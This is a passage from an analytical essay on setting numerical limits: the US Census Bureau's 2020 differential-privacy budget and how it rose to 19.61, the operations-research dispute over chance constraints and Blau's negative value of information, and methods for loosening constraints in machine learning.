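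If a standard has no number, people have to agree on what its words mean. In the government-commissioned workshops, participants moderately supported "careful and competent" as a benchmark but often found it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering judging lane-keeping systems against a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This benchmark is more concrete, but examiners would still have to decide how close is too close.

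International rules are also moving towards case-by-case judgement. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems built around a safety case, a structured argument from the manufacturer that its system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The vehicles must at least match a competent human driver, and manufacturers must monitor and report the vehicles' performance on the road (UN News, 2026). Outsiders can contest a manufacturer's assumptions about braking and reaction time only if they can see the safety case.

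Britain has not yet completed its own system. The consultation was due to run until September 2026, and the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

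## The privacy-loss budget of the 2020 United States census

For the 2020 census, the United States Census Bureau published a numerical limit on how much its tables could reveal about any one person, whereas Britain left numbers out of its safety principles for automated vehicles. The census tables count the people in each city block by race, ethnicity and whether they are old enough to vote. States use them to redraw voting districts, and census data also guide at least $675 billion of federal spending a year. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential.

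The 2020 census posed a constrained optimisation problem outside AI. The Census Bureau had to publish the most accurate tables it could while keeping the total privacy loss within a budget. The budget is the cost limit, and accuracy takes the place of the return. Between 2019 and 2021, a committee of the Bureau's executives raised the budget from 6 to 19.61, mainly because people who use census data found the earlier versions too inaccurate.

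### What epsilon limits

Exact tables can reveal individual answers even if they name nobody. Data & Society's *Balancing Data Utility and Confidentiality in the 2020 US Census* (2019) cites a talk in which John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, said the Bureau released over 150 billion statistics after the 2010 census. That is nearly 500 for each person counted. Each exact statistic works like an equation about the underlying records, and with enough equations a computer can reconstruct many of those records.

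The Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy and added random noise to the counts. The guarantee compares two sets of records that differ in one person's entry. Suppose that one set contains Alice's real answers and the other replaces them with default answers. For any possible result E,

probability of E with Alice's answers ≤ e^ε × probability of E with the default answers

The same holds with the two sets exchanged. (The Bureau's later versions add an allowance, δ, to the right-hand side, and the Bureau sets δ at one in ten billion when it quotes ε.) If ε is 0, every result is equally likely either way, so the tables reveal nothing that depends on Alice's own answers, though they can still reveal facts about her neighbourhood.

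The factor e^ε also limits how far the tables can shift an attacker's odds. Suppose an attacker starts with a 50 per cent guess about one of Alice's answers. Ignoring δ, the guarantee allows the following:

| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence the attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 12.2 | about 200,000 | 99.9995% |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | 99.9999997% |

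At values above about 5, the guarantee permits near-certainty, so on its own it no longer tells Alice much.

The real risk may be far lower than the differential privacy bound, which covers the worst case, including an attacker who already knows everyone else's answers. Differential privacy gives an upper bound on the risk, and a trial attack gives a lower bound. The gap between the two can be wide when ε is large, as a diagram on the blog *Ted is writing things* illustrates.

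Specialists have also found such values awkward to interpret. In the final version of the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the panel removed an earlier claim about what the privacy loss implied for the likelihood ratio, the quantity that e^ε bounds, and explained the removal in a footnote.

### Trial versions at a nearly constant budget

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior career executives, controlled the budget. In September 2019 it set ε at 6 for a trial that applied the new method to the 2010 census records, so that users could compare the results with tables they already had. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) reports that the committee saw how accurate the tables would be at several budgets before it decided. The Bureau's ultimate goal, according to the memorandum, was to use the lowest ε that would "support the legitimate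 needs of our users".

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), who built the system, write in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that designers typically seek the greatest accuracy for a given budget, but that the committee generally tried to "minimize the privacy-loss parameter given a lower bound on utility". The committee therefore set a return floor, as the warehouse manager did, but the Bureau announced this in advance.

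| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Average error in the population of counties under 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 28.49% |
| May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.72% |
| September 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.37% |
| November 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.38% |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 0.72% (3.7 people) |
| June 2021, final | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 1.3 people |

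The first version quickly drew objections. Several assessments presented at a workshop in December 2019 found limitations in it, according to *Privacy-Protected 2010 Census Demonstration Data* from NHGIS, a service that distributes census statistics to researchers. The demographers who run NHGIS also worried about the scope and quality of future census data, as they state in *Differentially Private 2010 Census Data*.

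The Bureau kept the privacy-loss budget for people at ε = 4 through three more versions, so that changes in accuracy would show whether its software was improving. In the smallest counties, the average error fell from 28 per cent to under 3 per cent by May 2020 under the same budget. As with the weak algorithms in Safety Gym, loosening the limit in 2019 would have made up for faults in the software, here at the expense of privacy.

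The Bureau's newsletters of April 2021 give a total of 4.5 for each of the four trial versions, but the memorandum and Abowd and colleagues' paper give 6 for each of the first two.

### The target behind 12.2

By early 2021, users were telling the Census Bureau that the November version still had unacceptably large errors in some of their most important tables. The Bureau blamed the fixed budget in *New DAS Phase*, a newsletter for data users, and promised to use a larger one in future versions.

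To decide how much larger, it set an accuracy target. In any area of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the original records at least 95 per cent of the time. The Census Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements* traces this target to sample cases from the Department of Justice, which enforces the Voting Rights Act, and to comments from other users.

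The Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* explains the figure of 500. Users had told the Bureau that most redistricting takes place in jurisdictions of 2,500 people or fewer. Dividing 2,500 people into four or five districts gives 500 to 625 in each, and a jurisdiction of only 500 is unlikely to divide itself. The target concerns the largest group because that group may be able to form a district that elects its preferred candidate. The newsletter doesn't explain why the Bureau chose 5 percentage points or 95 per cent.

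Staff then used the 2010 records to search for the smallest budget that met the target. Tuning the system on the 2020 records would have leaked information about those records through the settings. For each level of geography, from the nation down to the block, staff found the smallest budget that met the target when every other level had an unlimited budget. They then combined the levels one by one, increasing the budgets until the results met the target again. The work took about five months and over 600 runs, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021).

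The resulting budget was 12.2, which the Bureau disclosed in a court declaration on 13 April 2021. Two weeks later it released versions of the tables at 12.2 and 4.5, so outsiders could see what the larger budget achieved. The Census Bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports that, at 12.2, 99.52 per cent of places and similar areas with 500 to 549 people were within the 5 points.

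### The rise to 19.61

The April version therefore met its target with room to spare, but the committee still raised the budget. Users had until 28 May to comment, and the committee decided on 8 June. The press release from the Census Bureau (2021) lists their objections and its responses:

| Objection to the April version | Response |
|---|---|
| Tables for tribal areas had become less accurate | Changed how the software groups areas |
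| Errors varied with an area's size and racial diversity | Changed how the software processes the noisy counts |
| Race and ethnicity tables needed to be more accurate | Gave them more of a larger budget |
| Tables for towns and neighbourhoods needed to be more accurate | Changed the grouping and the allocation of the budget |
| Occupancy rates needed to be more accurate | Raised the housing budget |
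| Block tables should be almost exact | Refused, because this would defeat the privacy protection |

The table lets readers separate software improvements from privacy concessions, which few of the earlier cases allow. It also shows that all six objections that changed the budget came from people who wanted more accuracy. The Bureau had invited comments about confidentiality too, but the press release mentions no request for stronger protection.

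The reason for 12.2 is much easier to check than the reason for 19.61. An outsider can test whether a budget of 12.2 meets the redistricting target, and can argue that 5 points is too strict. The press release gives no numerical target for the later improvements, so a reader can't tell why the committee stopped at 19.61 rather than 16 or 22. Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's acting director, said the decisions struck the best balance between usable statistics and privacy. The announcement includes no estimate of how many more people an attacker could identify at 19.61 than at 12.2.

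After the decision, users asked for a way to judge how it affected accuracy. The Bureau published error figures on 1 July, according to the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*. Abowd and colleagues later reported that the final settings met the redistricting target in places with as few as 200 to 249 people, below the 500 the Bureau had aimed for.

### What the total conceals

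From September 2020, the Bureau measured privacy loss internally in another unit, ρ, which it could add up across tables. The method adds noise with a standard deviation of Δ/√(2ρ), where Δ measures how much one person's record can change a set of counts. Moving one person from one county to another lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so Δ = √2 and the standard deviation is 1/√ρ.

In the April version, county populations received a ρ of about 0.027, so the noise had a standard deviation of 6.1 people. In the final settings they received 0.213, which reduced the standard deviation to 2.2 people. The average error should be about 80 per cent of the standard deviation, or 4.9 and 1.7 people, and the published averages were 4.91 and 1.75.

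The same accounts show that a higher total did not weaken every protection. The share of the budget for people that went to block-level tables fell from just over half in April to 4 per cent in the final version. This reduced the ρ for blocks from 0.53 to 0.10, although the total for people rose from 1.05 to 2.56. Abowd and colleagues write that the block allocation mainly controls how well the system protects people's locations, so this protection improved. In exchange, the ρ for groups of neighbouring blocks rose from 0.18 to 0.78. Someone who saw only the change from 12.2 to 19.61 would assume that the Bureau had weakened every protection.

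The total also excludes the counts that the Bureau published exactly, which have infinite privacy loss under differential privacy. These are each state's population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied institutions such as prisons and dormitories. The budget of 19.61 covers only the redistricting tables. The committee set separate parameters for a more detailed set of tables, which the Bureau planned to publish in May 2023.

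### The budget as a social choice

Before the first trial, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) had treated accuracy and privacy as competing uses of the same data in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*. They proposed that an agency should raise the budget until the benefit to society of a little more accuracy equals the harm from the privacy given up for it. In the toy example, this means the shadow price should equal the value that people place on one unit of privacy. Because everyone shares the same published tables, individuals cannot choose their own level of privacy, and the agency has to weigh the preferences of the whole population.

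In the Bureau's experiments after the data release, Abowd and colleagues raised the ρ for people by 10 per cent and found that errors fell by roughly 3 per cent. The average error in a block's population fell from 4.85 to 4.69 people. The same change raises ε by about 1, so it multiplies the worst-case factor e^ε by about 2.7.

Nobody can tell from these figures whether the change would be worthwhile, because that also depends on the value of privacy. Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that economists know too little about what people would give up for either privacy or accuracy. None of the Bureau's announcements includes an estimate. Instead, the committee asked users what accuracy they needed, which measures the benefit of accuracy according to the people who gain most from it.

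An average value for the whole country would also hide which groups lose the most accuracy or privacy. People in small communities are often the easiest to identify, but their statistics are also distorted the most by noise that changes a count by a few people. The tribal areas whose tables became less accurate in April 2021 had reasons to want both more accuracy and more privacy. Treating the budget as a social choice makes this conflict explicit but does not resolve it.

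Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, studied how organisations were making such decisions and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed an Epsilon Registry, a public record of how organisations had put differential privacy into practice, so that organisations could learn from one another's choices and outsiders could question them. The Bureau's own record largely serves these purposes. It contains the budget, its division among the tables and the objections behind each change, but little about why the Bureau considered the remaining privacy risk acceptable.

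### How people understood the number

Publishing ε did not make it easy to understand. Data & Society's report found in 2019 that many people with a stake in the census did not know what to think. In June 2021, an Associated Press story carried by News Center Maine compared ε to a dial, with more privacy at the low settings and more accuracy at the high ones. The comparison is right about the direction of the trade-off but doesn't convey its scale. The last increase, from 12.2 to 19.61, raised ε by 61 per cent, but it raised the budget measured in ρ by a factor of 2.4 and the worst-case factor e^ε by a factor of about 1,650.

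Even 19.61 is partly a matter of presentation. The Bureau calculated ε separately for people and housing and added the two, which kept the figure comparable with earlier versions. Abowd and colleagues call it more accurate to add the two values of ρ and convert the total. A standard formula for this is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, it reproduces the converted totals of 4.36 and 11.14 that they give for the two April versions. For the final ρ of 2.63, it gives 18.19. The Bureau could have truthfully announced 18.19 instead, without changing the tables or the protection.

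danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, two researchers who studied the controversy, argued in 2022 that it was about more than technical detail. Many users had treated census counts as exact facts. Visible noise exposed uncertainty that had always been there, and this weakened their trust in the data and in the Bureau. On this account, the published number drew attention to an existing trade-off, and many people blamed the number for it.

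### Critics, defenders and a lawsuit

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, and 16 other states supported the suit, according to Social Explorer's *Sixteen States Sue to Block Census Bureau Data Privacy Method*. A research team led by Christopher Kenny studied the April version and concluded it was not good enough for redistricting. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement* (2021), the government cited two replies to the team's paper. One urged scepticism until other researchers had reviewed the paper. In the other, computer scientists and privacy experts said the paper contained a common but serious mistake. In late June, a three-judge federal court refused to block the method.

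The Bureau's main defence was that the noise was smaller than the errors in any census. It estimated that counting mistakes in 2010 left an average uncertainty of 960 people in a county's population, compared with 5 people from the noise at a budget of 12.2. For a block, the uncertainty was 6 people from counting mistakes and 3 from the noise.

This is strong evidence against the claim that noise ruined the population totals. It also weakens the case for raising the budget above 12.2 to improve them, since the noise in county totals was already tiny compared with the counting errors. But many of the objections that led to the final increase concerned race, ethnicity and occupancy, and the Bureau's newsletter does not compare noise with counting errors for those.

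### The number and the institution

The Census Bureau loosened the 2020 privacy-loss budget in public until users accepted the accuracy. Differential privacy made this openness possible, because the Bureau could publish its settings and code safely. In the censuses from 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected privacy by swapping some households' records between areas. That method also had a numerical setting, the swapping rate, but the Bureau kept the rate and its effect on accuracy secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection. Users therefore could not contest the rate or allow for the errors it caused.

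An organisation can still use differential privacy without being open about how it does so. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Uber had all developed versions by 2018, and Dwork and colleagues would have had little reason to propose a registry if publishing ε had been normal practice. The trial tables, the accuracy target, the deadline for comments and the list of objections all resulted from decisions by the Bureau. Outside institutions also contributed, since the Justice Department supplied test cases and the figure of 12.2 first appeared in a court filing.

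The next change to the privacy rules was much less open. In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned it from adding noise to its statistics. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that the department had neither posted details of the change nor asked the public or experts for comment. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

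The published record did not prevent false claims about the method either. In October 2025, Senator Jim Banks said that a "privacy formula" had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. The number of seats each state receives depends on its population, which the Bureau had published without noise. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who directs the organisation behind NHGIS, says in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* that the method could not have affected that number.

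Under the order, the Bureau can make tables less detailed or withhold them. Abowd expects the 2030 redistricting data to need a complete redesign and thinks most people who draw district maps would find the new tables unusable, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Bureau officials have since conceded that the order will make some data impossible to publish, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports.

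Publishing less detailed tables still involves a trade-off between privacy and accuracy, but because the counts are exact, there is no finite ε to compare with 19.61. Users will be able to see which tables have been removed, but not how much privacy their removal has gained. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, though the Bureau is already making important preparations for that census.

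## The dispute over chance constraints in operations research

The Census Bureau settled its privacy budget after a long argument with the people who used its tables. Decades earlier, operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan production, transport and investment, had argued over chance constraints, which cap the probability of a bad outcome. They disagreed about whether a planner can limit a risk without also putting a price on it.

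Charnes and Cooper, in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), presented the method as a way to plan under uncertainty. In 1974 Roger Blau published an example in which a planner who used it would have done better with less information. Defenders and critics were still exchanging replies in *Management Science* in 1987.

### A policy on heating oil

The method came out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to make, store and distribute heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recount that the first model treated the weather as a hostile opponent who could foresee the company's plans, which seemed a poor description of weather. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but it had run short several times and needed extraordinary measures, outside its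 control, to ease the crisis. The researchers therefore wanted a model in which the policy held almost all the time:

probability that supply covers demand ≥ α

The planner picks a required reliability α, say 95 per cent, and looks for the cheapest plan that meets it, without having to estimate the harm to a household that runs out of oil. Wets (1994), in *Challenges in Stochastic Programming*, gives the convenience of avoiding such estimates as one reason for using chance constraints. His other reasons include contracts that fix a system's reliability and knowledge of how much unreliability customers or the public will accept.

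A textbook by McCarl and Spreen (1997) gives an example that shows what the choice of α costs. A producer chooses among six products that use four resources, and the supply of three of those resources is uncertain. The model replaces each uncertain supply with its average minus Z standard deviations, where Z depends on α. Solving their equations, with normally distributed supplies, gives these results:

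| Required probability for each resource | Z | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10,420 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 9,880 |
| 95% | 1.65 | 9,730 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9,450 |

This is a trade-off curve. Between 90 and 95 per cent, each extra percentage point of reliability costs about 30 in profit, and between 95 and 99 per cent it costs about 70.

Even here, the stated probability needs explaining because it applies to each resource separately, and two of the uncertain resources limit production. If their supplies vary independently and each has a 95 per cent chance of being sufficient for the plan, the chance that both are sufficient is only about 90 per cent.

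The result also depends on what the planner assumes about the supplies. McCarl and Spreen calculate that a requirement of 87.5 per cent means subtracting 1.14 standard deviations if supplies follow a normal distribution, but 2.83 under a cautious formula that holds for any distribution. In their example, using the cautious formula lowers profit from about 9,940 to 9,240, a bigger change than raising the requirement from 90 to 99 per cent.

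### How information can have a negative value

*The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines the expected value of perfect information as the extra profit a planner could expect from knowing the uncertain outcomes in advance. In ordinary decision theory, this value is never negative, because the planner can ignore the information. Imperfect information, such as a survey, sample or forecast, is worth at least zero and at most as much as perfect information.

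Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which perfect information and a sample both had negative value, and perfect information was worth less than the sample. He called this an apparent dilemma and suggested a resolution.

Suppose an action earns 10 and causes harm only in a bad state, which has a probability of 5 per cent. A planner who limits the probability of harm to 5 per cent may take the action and earn 10.

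Now suppose that the planner learns the state before acting, and the limit must hold given that knowledge. In the bad state, harm is certain, so the limit rules out the action. The planner acts only in the good state and earns 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average, so perfect information is worth −0.5. Judged by reward alone, the planner should give up as much as 0.5 to avoid learning the state, even though learning it would prevent all the harm.

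An alarm that sounds in 60 per cent of bad states, and never in good ones, has the same drawback to a smaller degree. It sounds 3 per cent of the time, and the planner must then stop. When it is silent, the probability of the bad state is about 2 per cent, so the planner may act.

| What the planner learns | Expected reward | Probability of harm | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5% | 0 |
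| Whether the alarm sounds | 9.7 | 2% | −0.3 |
| The true state | 9.5 | 0% | −0.5 |

The values fall in the order Blau described, and the information that prevents the most harm appears to be worth the least.

This happens because of how the limit counts harm. A probability of harm below 5 per cent does not lower the objective, so reducing it brings no benefit, while no reward is large enough to justify a probability above 5 per cent. When news raises the probability above the limit, the planner has to give up reward to comply, and that loss is the only change in the objective.

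Putting a penalty on harm removes the problem. Suppose the planner subtracts 50 for each harmful outcome. Without information, the action is worth 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5. With information, the planner acts only in the good state and expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the information is worth 2. The information has a positive value whenever the penalty is above 10. At 10 or less it is worth nothing, because the planner would act in either state.

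The planner's decisions under the limit were still reasonable. Anyone who treats the harm as equal to losing between 10 and 200 units of reward would act without news and refuse after bad news. The mistake is judging the information by reward alone. To judge it properly, the planner has to weigh 0.5 of reward against a 5 per cent chance of harm, a comparison the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

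### Whether the limit applies before or after the news

One solution is to limit the overall probability of harm, averaged over everything the planner might learn. Charnes and colleagues allow both this total probability constraint and a conditional one. Under a total constraint, the planner in the example can learn the state and still act in both states, because harm occurs 5 per cent of the time overall. The reward stays at 10, so the information is worth zero.

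This fixes the arithmetic but creates a serious moral problem. The planner knows that the action will cause harm and takes it anyway, because the harm fits within the allowance. An oil company with a reliable forecast of a severe winter could likewise let its customers run out of oil and justify it by citing the mild years. Most people would expect a safety limit to apply to what the company knows at the time, but information can have a negative value under that kind of limit.

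The choice between a conditional and a total constraint affects how the method values information in general. To assess what information is worth, Charnes and colleagues recommend comparing ordinary decision rules with "clairvoyant" ones, which use the values of all the uncertain quantities. In the example, this comparison gives −0.5 with a conditional constraint and zero with a total one, and neither figure includes any benefit from preventing harm. *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) took up Blau's question and compared the best attainable results under different assumptions about what the planner knows.

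### The missing cost of failure

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) made a broader criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner makes a first decision, learns what happened and then pays for a correction. An oil company, for example, fills its tanks in autumn and buys emergency supplies if the winter is cold. The three argued that a chance constraint loses much of the practical usefulness of the recourse model it replaces. They found little evidence that people who applied chance constraints took the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

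McCarl and Spreen agree that the method's fundamental problem is that it gives no guidance on what to do when the plan fails. A limit of 5 per cent on the probability of a shortage also treats a shortage of one barrel the same as a shortage of a million. This mattered at Standard Oil, where somebody had to deal with the shortages that the new policy allowed.

Defenders of chance constraints can fairly reply that their framework allows recourse. Charnes and colleagues show that the standard two-stage recourse model is a special case of theirs, in which the constraints must hold with certainty and the objective includes the cost of the later correction. But in that case the planner has put a cost on failure, and the acceptable probability of failure no longer affects the decision.

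A limit can also imply a price that nobody has stated. Suppose that each barrel in storage costs 100, that unused oil is worthless and that each barrel of unmet demand costs q. One more barrel in storage costs 100 for certain and saves q only if demand exceeds the stock. At the best stock level, the two balance:

100 = q × probability of a shortage

A company that stores just enough to keep the probability of a shortage at 5 per cent therefore stores the same amount as one that prices a missing barrel at 2,000. At 1 per cent, the implied price is 10,000. Wets gives a more general version of this result for a restricted class of models and insists that chance constraints "need to be 'evaluated'" in this way, whatever the modeller's reason for including them.

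The implied price also changes for reasons unrelated to harm. If the cost of storing a barrel doubles to 200, a 5 per cent limit implies that a missing barrel costs 4,000, even though going without oil hurts customers no more than before. A company that kept the price at 2,000 would instead let the probability of a shortage rise to 10 per cent. Customers may well prefer the fixed limit, since it protects them when oil becomes expensive. The company then pays the whole increase, and it should understand that it has promised to do so.

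### Replies from the defenders

Charnes and Cooper answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), complaining that he had moved from one basic model to philosophical objections that he only sketched. They answered Hogan and colleagues in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983), arguing that the critics had constructed a simple, artificial example to condemn the whole method and had analysed that example incorrectly.

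Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called the issue "only tangential" and stood by their conclusions. An error in the example would weaken their case, but the complaint that a probability limit leaves out the cost of failure doesn't depend on any one example.

A more substantial defence is that the planner may be following a rule that someone else has set. Charnes and colleagues, who introduced the method, describe a chance constraint as the expression of a policy. If a regulator or a contract requires 95 per cent reliability, the planner has no preference to explain, and it is rational under that rule to want to avoid unwelcome news.

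That explains the planner's behaviour but creates a problem for whoever wrote the rule. Suppose a food company may sell a batch if the chance of contamination, given what it knows, is at most 5 per cent. The company then has a reason not to test batches that are just within the limit. A regulator can make testing compulsory, but has to decide whether the illness prevented justifies the cost of the tests and the discarded food. The regulator then makes the trade-off instead of the planner, and the public may have more influence over that decision.

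Another defence is that people don't always maximise. McCarl and Spreen say the only basis in decision theory for chance constraints is Herbert Simon's principle of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficer can reasonably ignore harm below the limit. But the planner in the example satisfices only on harm and still maximises reward, so would give up some reward to avoid the news. A planner who was also content with any reward above 9 would have no reason to do so, but would have to choose a second threshold.

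### The search for an equivalent preference

Some researchers hoped to show that a chance constraint was an ordinary preference in another form. If a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the planner values them, always led to the same decisions as the constraint, information would have its usual value. *On the "Bayesability" of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986) proves that there is generally no such function. When there are finitely many options and the one with the best objective might miss the goal, no utility function gives the same solutions as the constraint at every level of the limit.

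The example with a reward of 10 shows why. With a limit of 5 per cent the planner acts, and a price on the harm can lead to the same decision only if it is at most 200. With a limit of 4 per cent the planner does not act, and the price must then be at least 200. At exactly 200 the planner is indifferent, so no single price reproduces both decisions. A limit can match a price in one situation, as in the oil example, but the matching price changes with the limit.

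Jagannathan had instead used a utility function under which information behaved normally, in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this changed the problem and so did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan, in *Response*, gave a counterexample to a mathematical claim on which he said LaValle's objection relied. In the same issue, Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

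LaValle's objection is persuasive for Blau's example. Adding a utility function may well be the right advice for a planner, but it changes the planner's question. It also implies that the probability limit alone was not enough to value the news.

### Revising the limit after seeing its price

Chance constraints can still be defended on practical grounds. A manager can set a provisional limit, see how much profit a slightly different one would bring, and revise it. The limit is then a starting point for discussion, and nobody has to state a price in advance.

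McCarl and Spreen's example of a producer illustrates the revision. Suppose that a manager starts at 90 per cent reliability and is willing to give up at most 40 in profit for each extra percentage point. Going from 94 to 95 per cent costs about 37, and going from 95 to 96 costs about 44, so the manager stops at 95. To the nearest percentage point, a penalty of 40 for each point of unreliability would have led to the same plan.

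Revising the limit therefore restores the trade-off that the limit was meant to avoid. For the same reason, it removes the negative value of information. In the earlier example, giving up the action without news means losing 10 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of harm, or 200 per harm avoided. After bad news, it means losing 10 to avoid a harm that is otherwise certain, or 10 per harm avoided. A manager who sees both figures and would pay 50 to prevent the harm will take the action in the first case, give it up in the second and be willing to pay for the news.

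With this procedure, the manager still does not have to price a failure from scratch, and many people find it easier to judge whether one more point of reliability is worth 44. Wets describes investors who similarly choose a point on a curve of risk against expected return.

Wets wrote in 1994 that very few researchers had investigated how models based on reliability relate to models based on cost, and listed the question among the field's open challenges. Researchers were still taking limits as given in 2026, when robot benchmarks used an inherited limit of 25.

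## Proposals for choosing a limit openly

A manager who loosens a reliability requirement after seeing how much profit it costs is making a trade-off, and outsiders rarely learn how the manager made it. Researchers have proposed five ways to make this choice more open. Developers can let the limit loosen for a penalty stated in advance, or have software infer the limit from either people's judgements or experts' behaviour. They can also base the limit on an outside measurement, or calculate the whole trade-off curve and let the system's users choose.

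### Loosening a limit at a stated cost

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) proposes adjusting the limits during training, because developers often can't tell how much a requirement will affect performance until they have trained the system. The developer supplies a starting limit and a relaxation cost, which is a formula for how much to subtract from the score as the limit loosens. Training then searches for the best policy and the best amount of loosening at the same time.

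The warehouse robot's best return at limit d is 10√d. If the starting limit is 16 contacts and u is the number of extra contacts allowed, the method maximises

10√(16 + u) − h(u)

where h(u) is the relaxation cost. The limit loosens until one more contact would add as much to the relaxation cost as it adds to the return. At that point the marginal relaxation cost equals the shadow price:

h′(u) = 5/√(16 + u)

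With a relaxation cost of u²/18, the marginal cost is u/9. It equals the shadow price at u = 9, where both are 1 parcel per contact, so the final limit is 25. With a relaxation cost of u²/48, the two are equal at u = 20 and the final limit is 36. The last column of the table is for the better hardware that raised the trade-off curve to 12√d.

| Relaxation cost | Final limit | Parcels per shift | Final limit with better hardware |
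|---|---|---|---|
| u²/18 | 25 | 50 | 26.5 |
| u²/48 | 36 | 60 | 39 |
| u²/92.4 | 49 | 70 | 54 |

When the hardware improves, the relaxed limit rises only from 36 contacts to 39, whereas under a fixed penalty weight contacts rise from 36 to 52. The relaxed limit moves much less because each extra contact adds a larger penalty than the one before.

The value judgement now lies in choosing the relaxation cost. A team can reach any limit above 16 by choosing a suitable formula, so a manager who wants 70 parcels can ask for u²/92.4. Outsiders would find that formula harder to judge than a number of contacts. The relaxation cost is also only a subtraction inside the training objective, and the people working near the shelves receive nothing when the limit loosens.

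Still, a company that published its starting limit, relaxation cost and final limit would show outsiders more than one that published only the final limit. They could see how far it had loosened the limit and the rate at which it had agreed to trade a looser limit for better performance. Publishing all three works best if the company commits to the relaxation cost formula before it sees the trade-off curve.

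When a system has several limits, the method loosens some more than others. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives a simple rule for a relaxation cost of (β/2)u²:

u = λ/β

Here λ is the multiplier, which equals the shadow price at the solution. If two limits have the same β, the one with twice the shadow price loosens twice as much. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (2024) describes this as adapting each requirement to its "underlying difficulty". Li and colleagues did something similar by hand when they gave harder robot tasks looser limits. The same objection applies, because a limit that is hard to meet may also be the one that prevents the worst harm. A developer could address this by giving limits on dangerous harms a much higher β, but would need evidence about harm to choose the values.

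Hounie and colleagues tested their method on image classification with several possible invariances, meaning changes to a picture that should leave the answer the same. They also tested it on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, using data that differed between devices. They report advantages in both settings. Loosening makes sense for invariances because a requirement may be wrong for the data. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits should tolerate a small rotation, but a half turn changes a 6 into a 9. A limit on injuries does not become wrong because it is hard to meet.

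Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to systems that learn by trial and error. They address the problem that nobody knows the trade-off between reward and constraints before training. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the method to limit a forecast's error at each future time step, and explains that the effect of tightening one limit depends on the model, the data and the algorithm.

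*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the method to the fine-tuning of language models, with a limit on each case instead of on the average. This avoids the problem in Safe RLHF, where very harmless answers could offset harmful ones in the average. The paper relaxes the limit on the grounds that a single limit may be too strict in some rare cases. A smaller β allows more loosening, and as β grows the original limit returns. But if the rare cases are dangerous requests, loosening the limit for them would defeat its purpose.

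### Learning a limit from judgements

People often find it easier to say whether a particular run was acceptable than to choose a numerical limit. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car that leaves its lane. This may be right at low speed to avoid a pothole, but wrong at high speed on a clear road. A fixed limit on time outside the lane would treat both cases alike, but a person watching could tell them apart.

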